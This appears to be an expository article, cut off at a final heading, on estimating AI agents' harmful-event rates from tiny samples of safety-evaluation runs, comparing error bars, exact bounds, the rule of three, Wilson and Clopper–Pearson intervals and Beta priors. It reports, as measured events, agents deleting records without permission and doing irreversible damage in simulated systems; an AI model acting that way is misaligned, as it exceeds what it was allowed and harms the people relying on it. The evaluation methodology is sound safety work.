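# Predictive Inference from Very Small Samples of AI Safety Evaluation Trials

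## What a few safety trials are used to conclude

In statistics, predictive inference uses observed outcomes to give probabilities for outcomes not yet observed. AI safety evaluations often have very few observed outcomes. An evaluator tests an AI agent (a language model that does tasks by itself, running commands and using software tools) for some harmful action, repeats the test three, ten or twenty times, and counts how often the action occurs. People then draw conclusions from that count about use on a far larger scale.

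Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on a task in which it could delete records it has no permission to touch, and it never does. Whoever decides whether to release the agent wants to know what it will do in the next run, the next ten and the next thousand. Ten runs without a deletion are much better evidence that the next run will have none than that the next thousand will have none.

### Why the samples are so small

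An ordinary benchmark question takes one model call and a comparison with an answer key. *Mid-Harness* (2026) explains that each trial of an agent working at a command line needs a fresh software environment and a long series of model calls interleaved with commands, so a repetition repeats the whole trajectory. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, the median task took 28 steps and 10.5 minutes, not counting setup and grading, and the evaluation stopped at three runs per task. Safety tests can run much longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports ten attempts by one model at a 32-step simulated network attack, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours.

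Specialist labour adds to the cost. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention a contract-reading test of 510 documents that law students and attorneys annotated for an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a document. They also point out that a large test set becomes several small ones when evaluators look at each kind of task separately. More than 60 mathematicians helped to build FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

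Repeated safety trials also leave few runs to draw on once they are divided among models, tasks and conditions. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, counted how often agents did irreversible damage across 2,128 runs in a simulated business system. The runs covered nine models and twenty tasks, so most model–task pairs had 8 or 16 runs and a few had 32. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate a computer, reports ten runs per model in one condition, with 10, 1 and 0 successes for three models. *AgentAudit* (2026) ran each of its 45 model–task pairs once and warns that a single lucky or unlucky run can move a score. Ten runs without an event also occur in real evaluations. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published dangerous-capability test in which two models failed all ten runs at each of four prepared milestones.

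### Trials, events and the event rate

A *trial*, or *run*, is one execution of a safety test on an AI system, from start to scored outcome. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes trials from tasks: an evaluator may sample many tasks, and may also sample many attempts at one task by an agent with a fixed configuration. The ten runs in the example are all attempts at the same task.

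The *event* is the outcome the test looks for, here an unauthorised deletion. A *clean run* is a trial without the event. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the event is the agent's success, so a failed attempt counts as a clean run. The *event rate*, written θ, is the long-run share of trials in which the event would occur if the evaluator could repeat the test forever. Nobody ever observes θ, and it depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a different way of provoking the harm, or a stricter scoring rule, changes the rate even when the model is unchanged.

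Khurdi describes a single observed run as "one draw from a distribution", and the data support this. No model damaged the system in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. If that were its true rate, ten runs would all show no damage about 18% of the time.

Trials are *exchangeable* when their order carries no information, so an evaluator could shuffle the results without losing anything relevant. Khurdi loads a fresh database for every run, which helps to meet this condition. An agent that kept notes between runs would break it, as would a developer who patched the agent after the fifth run. A forecast also requires the eleventh run to be exchangeable with the first ten. This is easy to accept if the eleventh run is one more execution of the test, but it is a much larger assumption if that run is a customer's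 own task. Kaur lists two requirements for generalising from test to deployment, besides a sufficient sample: the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts tested. An evaluator cannot establish either one by calculation from the ten results.

### An update over two candidate rates

A simplified example illustrates the terms of Bayesian statistics. Suppose that θ can only be 1% or 20%, and that before the test the evaluator gives each value a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a candidate rate is the probability of the observed results if that rate were the true one. For ten clean runs, it is (1 − θ)¹⁰. Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the evaluator's distribution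 after seeing the trials.

| Candidate θ | Prior | Likelihood of ten clean runs | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 | 0.452 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.80¹⁰ = 0.107 | 0.054 | 0.106 |

The ten clean runs have moved the odds from even to about 8.4 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The trials contribute only this factor, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods, and the rest of the conclusion comes from the prior. An evaluator who started with a 90% probability on the higher rate would still give it 52% after the same ten runs.

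A *predictive distribution* gives the probabilities of future outcomes, averaged over what is still unknown about θ. With the even prior, the probability of an event in the next run is 0.894 × 1% + 0.106 × 20%, or about 3.0%, down from 10.5% before the test. Each clean run makes another clean run more likely, so exchangeable runs are not independent for someone who does not know θ.

The same averaging gives an 18% chance of at least one event in the next ten runs. For the next thousand runs it gives an average of 30 events, which is misleading because a count of 30 would almost never occur. An agent with the 1% rate would produce about 10 events, and an agent with the 20% rate about 200. The evaluator doesn't know which agent this is, and using a single best guess for θ would hide that uncertainty.

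### Three questions about the same ten runs

When people ask whether an agent "is safe" after ten clean runs, they may be asking any of three questions, and each needs a different kind of answer.

**What is the event rate?** This question is about θ, and the usual answer is a range. A *credible interval* contains θ with a stated posterior probability. A *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible ones, and the two-rate example shows how easily that happens. After ten clean runs, the posterior probability of the 20% rate is 10.6%, and the probability that an agent with a 20% rate passes ten runs is 10.7%. The two happen to be close because the prior was even. Under the prior that put 90% on the higher rate, the posterior probability rises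 to 52%, while the probability of passing stays at 10.7% because it does not depend on the prior. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the corresponding point about published safety bounds, that a credible bound does not limit how often a procedure errs at each fixed value of the unknown rate.

**What will the next runs show?** The relevant range here is a *predictive interval*, which should contain a future outcome with a stated probability. Even if the evaluator knew that θ was exactly 20%, the number of events in the next ten runs would still vary, with a probability of about 97% that it falls between zero and four. More testing narrows the range for θ but does not reduce this scatter. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, explains that this is why a prediction interval in regression is always wider than the confidence interval. With pass/fail trials, the same comparison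 holds for the share of events over a stated number of future runs, and the difference in width shrinks as that number grows.

In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomised experiments on how people read displays of the same findings. They concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. In a safety report, the equivalent mistake is to assume that a narrow range for the average rate makes the outcome of the next deployment predictable.

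**How bad are the rare cases?** A company that plans a million uses may care less about θ than about an outcome that occurs once in ten thousand runs, or about a single deletion of something nobody can restore. A *tail claim* is a statement about outcomes much rarer or more severe than any the trials could be expected to show. Ten runs without an event provide no direct evidence of how severe an event would be.

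A few clean trials provide very little evidence about how rare an event is. Kaur compares a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate half as large and computes the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of a clean record under the higher rate divided by its likelihood under the lower one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the record favours neither rate. After 520 clean trials the ratio is 0.77. After ten, by the same formula, it is 0.995, so anyone who began undecided between the two rates remains undecided. Clean records provide more evidence about common harms, because the strength of the evidence depends on whether the event, at the rate in dispute, would probably have occurred by now. Kaur calculates that 138 clean trials halve the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, and in the two-rate example above, ten runs were enough to change the odds by a factor of eight.

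*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with unsafe failures that testing has not yet revealed, whereas in the earlier examples the evaluator knew which event to look for. In its method, the evaluator keeps testing until an upper bound on the combined probability of these failures, the "missing mass", falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold therefore determines the number of trials, which cannot be fixed in advance at a round number such as ten.

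### The error bar that shrinks to nothing

Most readers of an evaluation expect an error bar, and most evaluators compute it in the same way. They take the observed share of events, p = k/n, where k is the number of events in n trials, and estimate its standard error, the typical distance between such a share and the true rate, as

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% interval is then p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this formula with 500 tasks and a 40% success rate, where it gives a sensible ±4.3 points. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robotics benchmark with ten episodes per task, gives the interval as about ±30 points for a success rate near 50% and ±19 points near 90%. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

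If the event occurs in none of ten runs, p is zero and the standard error is √(0 × 1/10) = 0. The reported event rate would be 0% ± 0, which implies certainty that the event never happens. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the interval has zero width whenever all the outcomes are the same.

The formula fails here because the true standard error depends on θ, which is unknown, and the evaluator uses the observed share in its place. This does little harm with hundreds of trials and a middling rate. But when all ten trials have the same outcome, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the agent. It would also be zero after ten thousand clean runs.

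An agent with a true event rate of 10% will complete ten runs without an event 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.349). Each time, this formula gives an interval of zero width at 0%, so its nominal 95% interval misses the agent's true rate in at least 35% of tests. The formula also fails when there is one event in ten runs, because it gives 10% ± 18.6 percentage points, an interval that includes impossible negative rates.

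Medicine has long experience with the zero-numerator problem, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but has not yet occurred in the data. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitoring and sees no harm in the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but 100 patients without harm do not show that it is zero. Ten clean runs of an agent leave the risk much more uncertain. Khurdi uses an exact method in place of the usual error bar. By that method, eight clean runs out of eight give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 36.9% for the event rate, and two more clean runs lower the upper end by only about six percentage points.

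## Estimating how often an event happens from pass/fail trials

The two-rate example allowed θ to be only 1% or 20%, but a real event rate can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator therefore needs a prior that spreads probability over that whole range and can be updated without listing every possible rate. The Beta distribution is such a prior for pass/fail trials.

### Updating a Beta prior

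A Beta(a, b) prior, where a and b are positive numbers, gives each rate a density (roughly, the amount of probability packed around it) proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

With a = b = 1, both exponents are zero and the density is flat. This is the *uniform prior*, under which θ is as likely to lie between 0 and 10% as between 50% and 60%. Setting a = b = ½ instead gives the *Jeffreys prior*, whose density is highest near 0 and 1. Statisticians use both as neutral starting points, although the two priors give different answers when no event has occurred.

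Each event multiplies the likelihood by θ and each clean run multiplies it by 1 − θ, so k events in n trials have the likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The number of orders in which the k events could fall is the same for every θ and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the result. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents:

θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

This is another Beta density, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The evaluator only has to add the number of events to a and the number of clean runs to b. D'Agostini's *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* derives the same rule for physicists who count rare signals.

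The posterior mean and variance are

mean = (a + k)/(a + b + n),

variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + n + 1).

The mean is also a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed share of events, k/n:

mean = w × a/(a + b) + (1 − w) × k/n, with w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

The weight w measures how much the prior influences the estimate. With ten real trials, a prior with a + b = 2 counts as two more trials and has a weight of 2/12, or 1/6, while the Jeffreys prior, with a + b = 1, has a weight of 1/11.

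| Result | Prior | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Uniform | Beta(1, 11) | 8.3% | 7.7 points |
| 0 of 10 | Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 10.5) | 4.5% | 6.0 points |
| 1 of 10 | Uniform | Beta(2, 10) | 16.7% | 10.3 points |
| 1 of 10 | Jeffreys | Beta(1.5, 9.5) | 13.6% | 9.9 points |

With a uniform prior and no events in ten runs, the posterior mean is the weighted average 1/6 × 50% + 5/6 × 0% = 8.3%. All of it comes from the prior mean of 50%, whose weight has fallen to 1/6 after ten runs. If the event occurs in one of the ten runs, the posterior mean doubles to 16.7%, because the observed share adds 5/6 × 10%, or another 8.3 points.

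D'Agostini gives the exact condition for the prior to stop mattering, which is that k must be much larger than a and n − k much larger than b. More clean runs satisfy only the second half of this condition, so while k remains zero, the answer still depends on the value of a in the prior, even after ten thousand clean runs.

### Upper bounds after ten clean runs

A release decision usually depends on how high the event rate might be, so the useful summary of a clean record is an upper bound. Different methods of computing a "95% upper bound" give results from about 17% to 30% for ten clean runs.

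The *exact one-sided confidence bound* uses no prior. For each candidate rate, the evaluator calculates the probability of a completely clean record, (1 − θ)ⁿ, and rejects the rates that make it less than 5%. The bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 10, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all ten runs less than one time in twenty. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the 99% bound, 36.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends that medical researchers use a zero-event formula that works at any confidence level, because the better-known rule of three works only at 95%.

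The *rule of three* puts the bound at 3/n, or 30% for ten runs. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now rely on it for side effects that no trial participant has had. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to physicians in 1983. One of their examples, also discussed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the result was compatible with the new agent having twelve times the risk of the old one.

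The rule is an approximation to the exact bound. Taking logarithms of (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

−ln(1 − θ) = 2.996/n.

The rule rounds 2.996 up to 3, which makes almost no difference, and replaces −ln(1 − θ) with θ. Since −ln(1 − θ) = θ + θ²/2 + θ³/3 + …, the replacement is accurate only if θ is small. With ten clean runs, −ln(1 − θ) equals 0.2996 at the exact bound, which is therefore 25.9%. The rule gives 30% because it drops the squared and higher terms. With three clean runs, it gives a useless bound of 100%, while the exact bound is 63%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples above 30.

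The same guide tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. This matters just as much when evaluating an agent. If the scoring script misses half of all unauthorised deletions, ten runs with no detected deletions put an upper bound of 25.9% on the rate of detected deletions, but about 52% on the rate of all unauthorised deletions.

A Bayesian bound is the value that the event rate θ falls below with 95% posterior probability. Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds x after n clean runs is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 23.8% for ten runs. The exact confidence bound has n in place of n + 1, so its value for ten clean runs equals the uniform-prior bound for nine. The Jeffreys bound has no simple formula, but any statistics package can compute it. For ten clean runs, it is the 95th percentile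 of Beta(0.5, 10.5), which is 17.1%.

| Clean runs | Exact confidence bound | Rule of three | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 100% | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

By 100 clean runs, the exact, rule-of-three and uniform-prior bounds are almost identical, but the Jeffreys bound is still about a third lower. More clean runs don't close this gap, because the Jeffreys prior has a = ½ rather than the uniform prior's a = 1, and only observed events would make that difference matter less.

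One event in ten trials raises the exact one-sided bound to 39.4%, the uniform-prior bound to 36.4% and the Jeffreys bound to 33.1%. For large N, *First time seeing a rare event* approximates the two-sided Jeffreys interval after one event in N trials as about 0.1/N to 4.7/N. At N = 10, this approximation gives an upper end of 47%, but the correct interval is 1.1% to 38.1%.

People who want to be cautious sometimes use the upper bound as if it were the rate, which can backfire. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes a case in which one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean, which also took account of what medical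 experts knew about the test, gave 5.3%. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, an evaluator who overstates how often a safety monitor raises false alarms will take each alarm less seriously than it deserves.

### Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

Most evaluation reports print a two-sided interval. Two standard confidence intervals for pass/fail data remain usable when every trial has the same outcome.

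The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends the exact bound to any observed number of events, k. Its upper limit is the rate at which k *or fewer* events would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which k *or more* would. For ten clean runs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 30.8%. That figure's closeness to the rule of three's 30% is a coincidence. The one-sided bound was lower, at 25.9%, because it puts the whole 5% error on one side. For one event in ten runs, the interval is 0.3% to 44.5%.

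The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees a minimum *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. If the trials are independent and share one rate θ, a 95% interval contains θ in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever θ is. Because counts are whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95%, and the interval is wider as a result.

The *Wilson interval* repairs the ordinary error bar. Instead of using the observed share p in the standard error, Wilson's method calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate and keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors from p:

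|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the two limits. With z = 1.96, the solution is

(p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) ± z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

When p = 0, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). After ten trials with no events, the upper limit is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. For one event in ten trials, the interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%.

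Wilson's interval is narrower than Clopper–Pearson's, but its coverage is only approximately 95% and can be lower for some event rates. For example, if an agent's true event rate is 1.7%, ten runs produce no events 84% of the time, and the interval then contains 1.7%. If one or more events occur, the interval starts at 1.8% or higher and excludes the true rate, so coverage is 84%. These misses overstate the rate, which is the less dangerous error in a safety test.

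### What confidence and credible intervals promise

Statisticians have argued for decades about which of the two kinds of interval to report, and both sides have reasonable arguments that matter for safety tests.

Defenders of confidence intervals want a guarantee that holds for each agent, whatever its true rate. The Jeffreys bound does not provide one. An agent with a true rate of 20% passes all ten runs 10.7% of the time, and the evaluator then reports a 95% upper bound of 17.1%, which is too low. For this agent, the bound fails about twice as often as the nominal 5%. The exact bound fails at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. It also uses no prior, so a developer cannot improve the result by choosing a favourable one.

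Defenders of credible intervals answer that a decision-maker has one record from one agent and wants a probability for that agent's rate, which a confidence level does not provide. D'Agostini takes this view, and treats "95% confident" as meaning 95% probable. To test whether someone really accepts the prior, he suggests also computing the 50% bound. Under the uniform prior, that bound is 6.1% after ten clean runs, so anyone who reports a 95% probability that the rate is below 23.8% must also accept even odds that it is above 6.1%. If that seems far too pessimistic for the agent, the uniform prior did not describe the evaluator's beliefs, and the 95% statement is no more trustworthy than the 50% one.

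Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about whether the evaluator's plans matter. Suppose one evaluator decides on ten runs and sees an event only in the last, while another decides to continue until the first event, which happens to come in run ten. Their records are identical and their likelihoods are both θ(1 − θ)⁹, up to a constant, so with the same prior they reach the same posterior. But their exact 95% upper confidence bounds differ. The bound is 39.4% for the evaluator who fixed the number of runs and 28.3% for the one who stopped at the first event. The second bound comes from solving (1 − θ)⁹ = 0.05, because under that plan the only records at least as favourable to the agent are those with nine or more clean runs before the first event. Bayesians find it absurd that an unobservable intention should change the conclusion drawn from the same ten runs. Frequentists count the stopping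 rule as part of the procedure, because a guarantee that ignored it would not hold if an evaluator stopped testing whenever the results looked good.

An institute that applies one pass mark to many agents has good reason to prefer the confidence bound, because its error rate holds for each of them. A company weighing the consequences of releasing one agent needs probabilities for θ, which only a posterior provides. For ten clean runs, though, the choice between these methods changes the bound less than the choice of prior does. The exact bound and the uniform-prior bound differ by two percentage points, while the bounds from the two "neutral" priors differ by almost seven.

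### The simulation by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova

Bowyer and colleagues tested how closely several types of interval match their stated coverage in small evaluations. In their experiment on independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

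They compared five methods: the ordinary error bar, which relies on a normal approximation; the Wilson interval; the Clopper–Pearson interval; the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and takes the middle range of the resampled averages; and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior.

The normal approximation, which gives the ordinary error bar, and the bootstrap both produced intervals that covered the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 trials, 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The authors recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and advise against the normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred trials. They don't give a precise cut-off because a safe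 sample size depends too much on the context.

The ordinary error bar fails partly because it has zero width when the event happens in none or all of the trials. If the true rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a zero-width interval is certain to miss it, and every possible count is equally likely. With ten trials, two of the eleven possible counts produce such an interval, so average coverage cannot exceed 9/11, or 82%. With three trials, the limit is 50%. The bootstrap has the same limit because resampling identical results only produces more identical results.

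For the Bayesian interval, the main experiment only confirms that the code works, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees 95% coverage on average, because for each possible count, 95% of the rates that produce it lie inside the interval. The experiment is a real test of the other methods.

In a fairer test in the paper's appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for inference but drew the true rates from three other distributions, concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, so they covered the true rate more often than their nominal level implies. This mismatch shrank quickly as the number of trials grew. They report similar results with the true success rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. They conclude that the Bayesian interval's coverage generally does not fall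 below that of the normal approximation and is often better, especially in small samples.

These checks support the advice against the ordinary error bar, but they provide little evidence about rare harms because the lowest fixed event rate they include is 5% (a 95% success rate with the labels reversed). For ten trials, coverage at any fixed rate, including lower ones, can be calculated without simulation by adding the probabilities of the counts whose interval contains that rate. The table gives this coverage for 95% intervals. The Bayesian interval is computed as in the paper's sample code, which cuts 2.5% of the posterior from each end.

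| True event rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 5% | 40.0% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 91.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 90.4% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is correct. After ten clean runs, this Bayesian interval runs from 0.23% to 28.5%. It cuts 2.5% of the probability from the lower end, which excludes the rates nearest zero, even though those rates fit a clean record best. If an agent's true rate is 0.1%, the interval from ten runs will never contain it, whatever the results. Putting the whole 5% in the upper tail when no event has occurred fixes this. The interval then runs from 0 to 23.8%, the uniform-prior bound calculated earlier.

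## Choosing a prior when there are almost no data

After ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound is 23.8% under the uniform prior and 17.1% under the Jeffreys prior, although statisticians recommend both for evaluators who know nothing about the event rate. Both have the form Beta(a, a), which treats events and clean runs symmetrically. Statisticians have defended four values of a as the right starting point: 1 (the uniform prior), ½ (Jeffreys), ⅓ (a "neutral" prior) and 0 (Haldane's prior). For records without events, the first three give these posterior means:

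| Result | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 14.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

The posterior mean after n clean runs is a/(n + 2a). For a = ½ this equals 1/(2n + 2), which is what the uniform prior gives after 2n clean runs. For a = ⅓, the neutral prior, it equals 1/(3n + 2), which is what the uniform prior gives after 3n. With ten clean runs, switching from the uniform prior to the neutral one therefore lowers the estimate as much as twenty more clean runs would. Evaluators would not let a developer add twenty imaginary runs to a record of ten, so the choice of a default prior needs an argument.

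### The uniform prior and the choice of scale

In slides on the history of Bayesian methods for categorical data, Agresti traces the uniform prior to Bayes in 1763 and Laplace in 1774. The usual argument for it is that the evaluator has no reason to think any rate more likely than another, and that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to rank them (Laplace's *principle of indifference*). *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) gives a more modern justification, which is that the uniform has the greatest entropy of all continuous distributions between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

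The difficulty is that a rate has more than one natural scale. An evaluator could just as well describe the agent by its log-odds, φ = ln(θ/(1 − θ)). Someone who knows nothing about θ knows nothing about φ either, so the principle of indifference should make φ flat as well. It cannot make both flat. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) points out that a flat density for θ turns into the logistic density for φ,

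e^φ/(1 + e^φ)²,

which peaks at φ = 0, a rate of 50%, and falls away on both sides. In terms of rates, the uniform prior gives 9% probability to the range from 1% to 10% and only 0.9% to the range from 0.1% to 1%. A prior that is flat in log-odds treats those two ranges almost equally. An evaluator who wonders whether an agent deletes records once in fifty runs or once in five hundred is thinking on something closer to the log-odds scale.

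R. A. Fisher made this objection in 1956, according to Agresti. Bayes may have had doubts of his own. *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* suggests they were part of the reason his paper did not appear in his lifetime.

One defense of the uniform prior is based on counts of events instead of θ. Before ten runs, the uniform prior gives every possible count, from zero to ten, the same probability of 1/11, and it is the only prior that makes all counts equally likely whatever the number of runs. Counts have no log-odds version, so the choice of scale doesn't affect this argument. But an evaluator who uses this prior must believe that ten deletions in ten runs are as likely as none, and hardly anyone would believe that about an agent that a company is preparing to release.

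### Jeffreys' rule

Harold Jeffreys looked for a recipe that would lead to the same prior whatever scale the statistician started from. It uses the *Fisher information*, I(θ), which measures how sharply a trial distinguishes a rate from rates close to it. For one pass/fail trial, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to its square root:

θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(−½), which is Beta(½, ½).

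The square root makes the rule independent of scale. On another scale φ, the Fisher information is I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|. Converting a probability density from θ to φ multiplies it by the same factor, |dθ/dφ|. An evaluator can therefore apply the rule to θ and convert the result to log-odds, or apply it directly to the log-odds, and get the same prior.

*A Bayesian test for excess zeros in a zero-inflated power series distribution* (2008) mentions another argument for the Jeffreys prior, that it lets the data change the evaluator's beliefs as much as possible on average, as measured by relative entropy. This seems to suit an evaluator who wants the data to dominate, but the underlying theorem is about large samples, so the argument is weaker for ten runs.

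Jeffreys' rule makes the prior depend on the evaluator's stopping plan. If the evaluator intends to continue until the first event, the Fisher information of the experiment is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), and the prior is proportional to θ⁻¹(1 − θ)^(−½). If the first event comes in run ten, the posterior mean is 9.5%, but an evaluator who had fixed the number of runs at ten would get 13.6% from the same record. Bayesians who object that private intentions should not affect the conclusion therefore cannot always use Jeffreys' rule.

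Defenders of the Jeffreys prior can point to its practical performance. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) finds a close connection between the Jeffreys and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and cites earlier work that treats the Jeffreys interval as a Clopper–Pearson interval corrected for counts being whole numbers. This is a good reason to use Jeffreys intervals across many ordinary evaluations, but it doesn't settle what to do when the count is zero, where the Jeffreys bound can fail more often than its nominal 5%.

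### Why Haldane's prior fails without an event

Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), has a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) compares the scales on which the default priors are flat. The uniform prior is flat in θ, the Jeffreys prior in arcsin(2θ − 1), and Haldane's prior in the log-odds.

E. T. Jaynes derived Haldane's prior from an invariance argument, which *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) extends to trials with more than two outcomes. Suppose an evaluator who knows nothing about an event's rate learns something that multiplies the odds of the event by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were. Jaynes reasoned that the evaluator is still completely ignorant, so the prior should not change. Multiplying the odds by a constant shifts the log-odds by a constant, and only a flat density on the log-odds, which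 is Haldane's prior, stays the same under every shift.

Haldane's prior also makes the posterior mean equal to k/n, the observed share, because a + b = 0 gives the prior no weight in the average.

A flat density over an infinitely long scale has an infinite total, so Haldane's prior is *improper*, meaning it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians often tolerate this because the posterior can still be a proper distribution, but here that requires at least one event and at least one clean run. After ten clean runs, the posterior density would be proportional to (1 − θ)⁹/θ. The area under this curve near zero is infinite, so no posterior mean or upper bound exists.

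Cutting the prior off at some very low rate produces an answer, but one that depends on the cut-off. If the evaluator excludes rates below one in ten thousand, the posterior mean after ten clean runs is 1.6%. With a cut-off at one in a million it is 0.9%, and at one in a billion, 0.6%. Replacing the prior's zero parameters with a small number is worse. Under a Beta(0.001, 0.001) prior, a single clean run gives a 98.6% probability that the rate is below one in a million.

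An undefined posterior fairly describes the evidence, because ten clean runs don't show how small the rate is, and a defender might therefore call it the correct result. But it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to release the agent.

### Kerman's neutral prior

Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, judges default priors by the posteriors they produce instead of deriving them from a principle. He argues that a neutral prior should produce a posterior with about half its probability on each side of the observed share of events.

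The common priors often fail this test when events are rare. After one event in ten runs, the posterior probability that the rate is above the observed 10% is 70% under the uniform prior, 56% under the Jeffreys prior and 39% under Haldane's. More trials don't remove the imbalance. Kerman finds that the uniform prior still puts about 74% of the posterior above the observed share when a very large sample contains a single event.

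His remedy follows from an approximation for the median of a Beta(a, b) distribution, (a − ⅓)/(a + b − ⅔). After k events in n trials, a Beta(a, a) prior gives a posterior median of about

(k + a − ⅓)/(n + 2(a − ⅓)).

Setting a = ⅓ removes the extra terms and leaves k/n. Under this neutral prior, after one event in ten runs, the probability that the true event rate is above the observed 10% is 51%.

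This argument does not cover records with no events. The observed share is then zero, and the whole posterior lies above it whatever the prior. Kerman says that in this case the prior must supply all the evidence that the rate differs from zero. He relies on the intuition that the probability of a rate below 1/n should be fairly high and closer to 1 than to ½. After ten runs with no events, the probability of a rate below 10% is 91% under the neutral prior and 69% under the uniform prior. An evaluator who does not share Kerman's intuition has no reason to prefer the first figure. The neutral prior also gives the lowest 95% upper bound of the three priors, 13.7%.

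### The case for the uniform prior after a clean record

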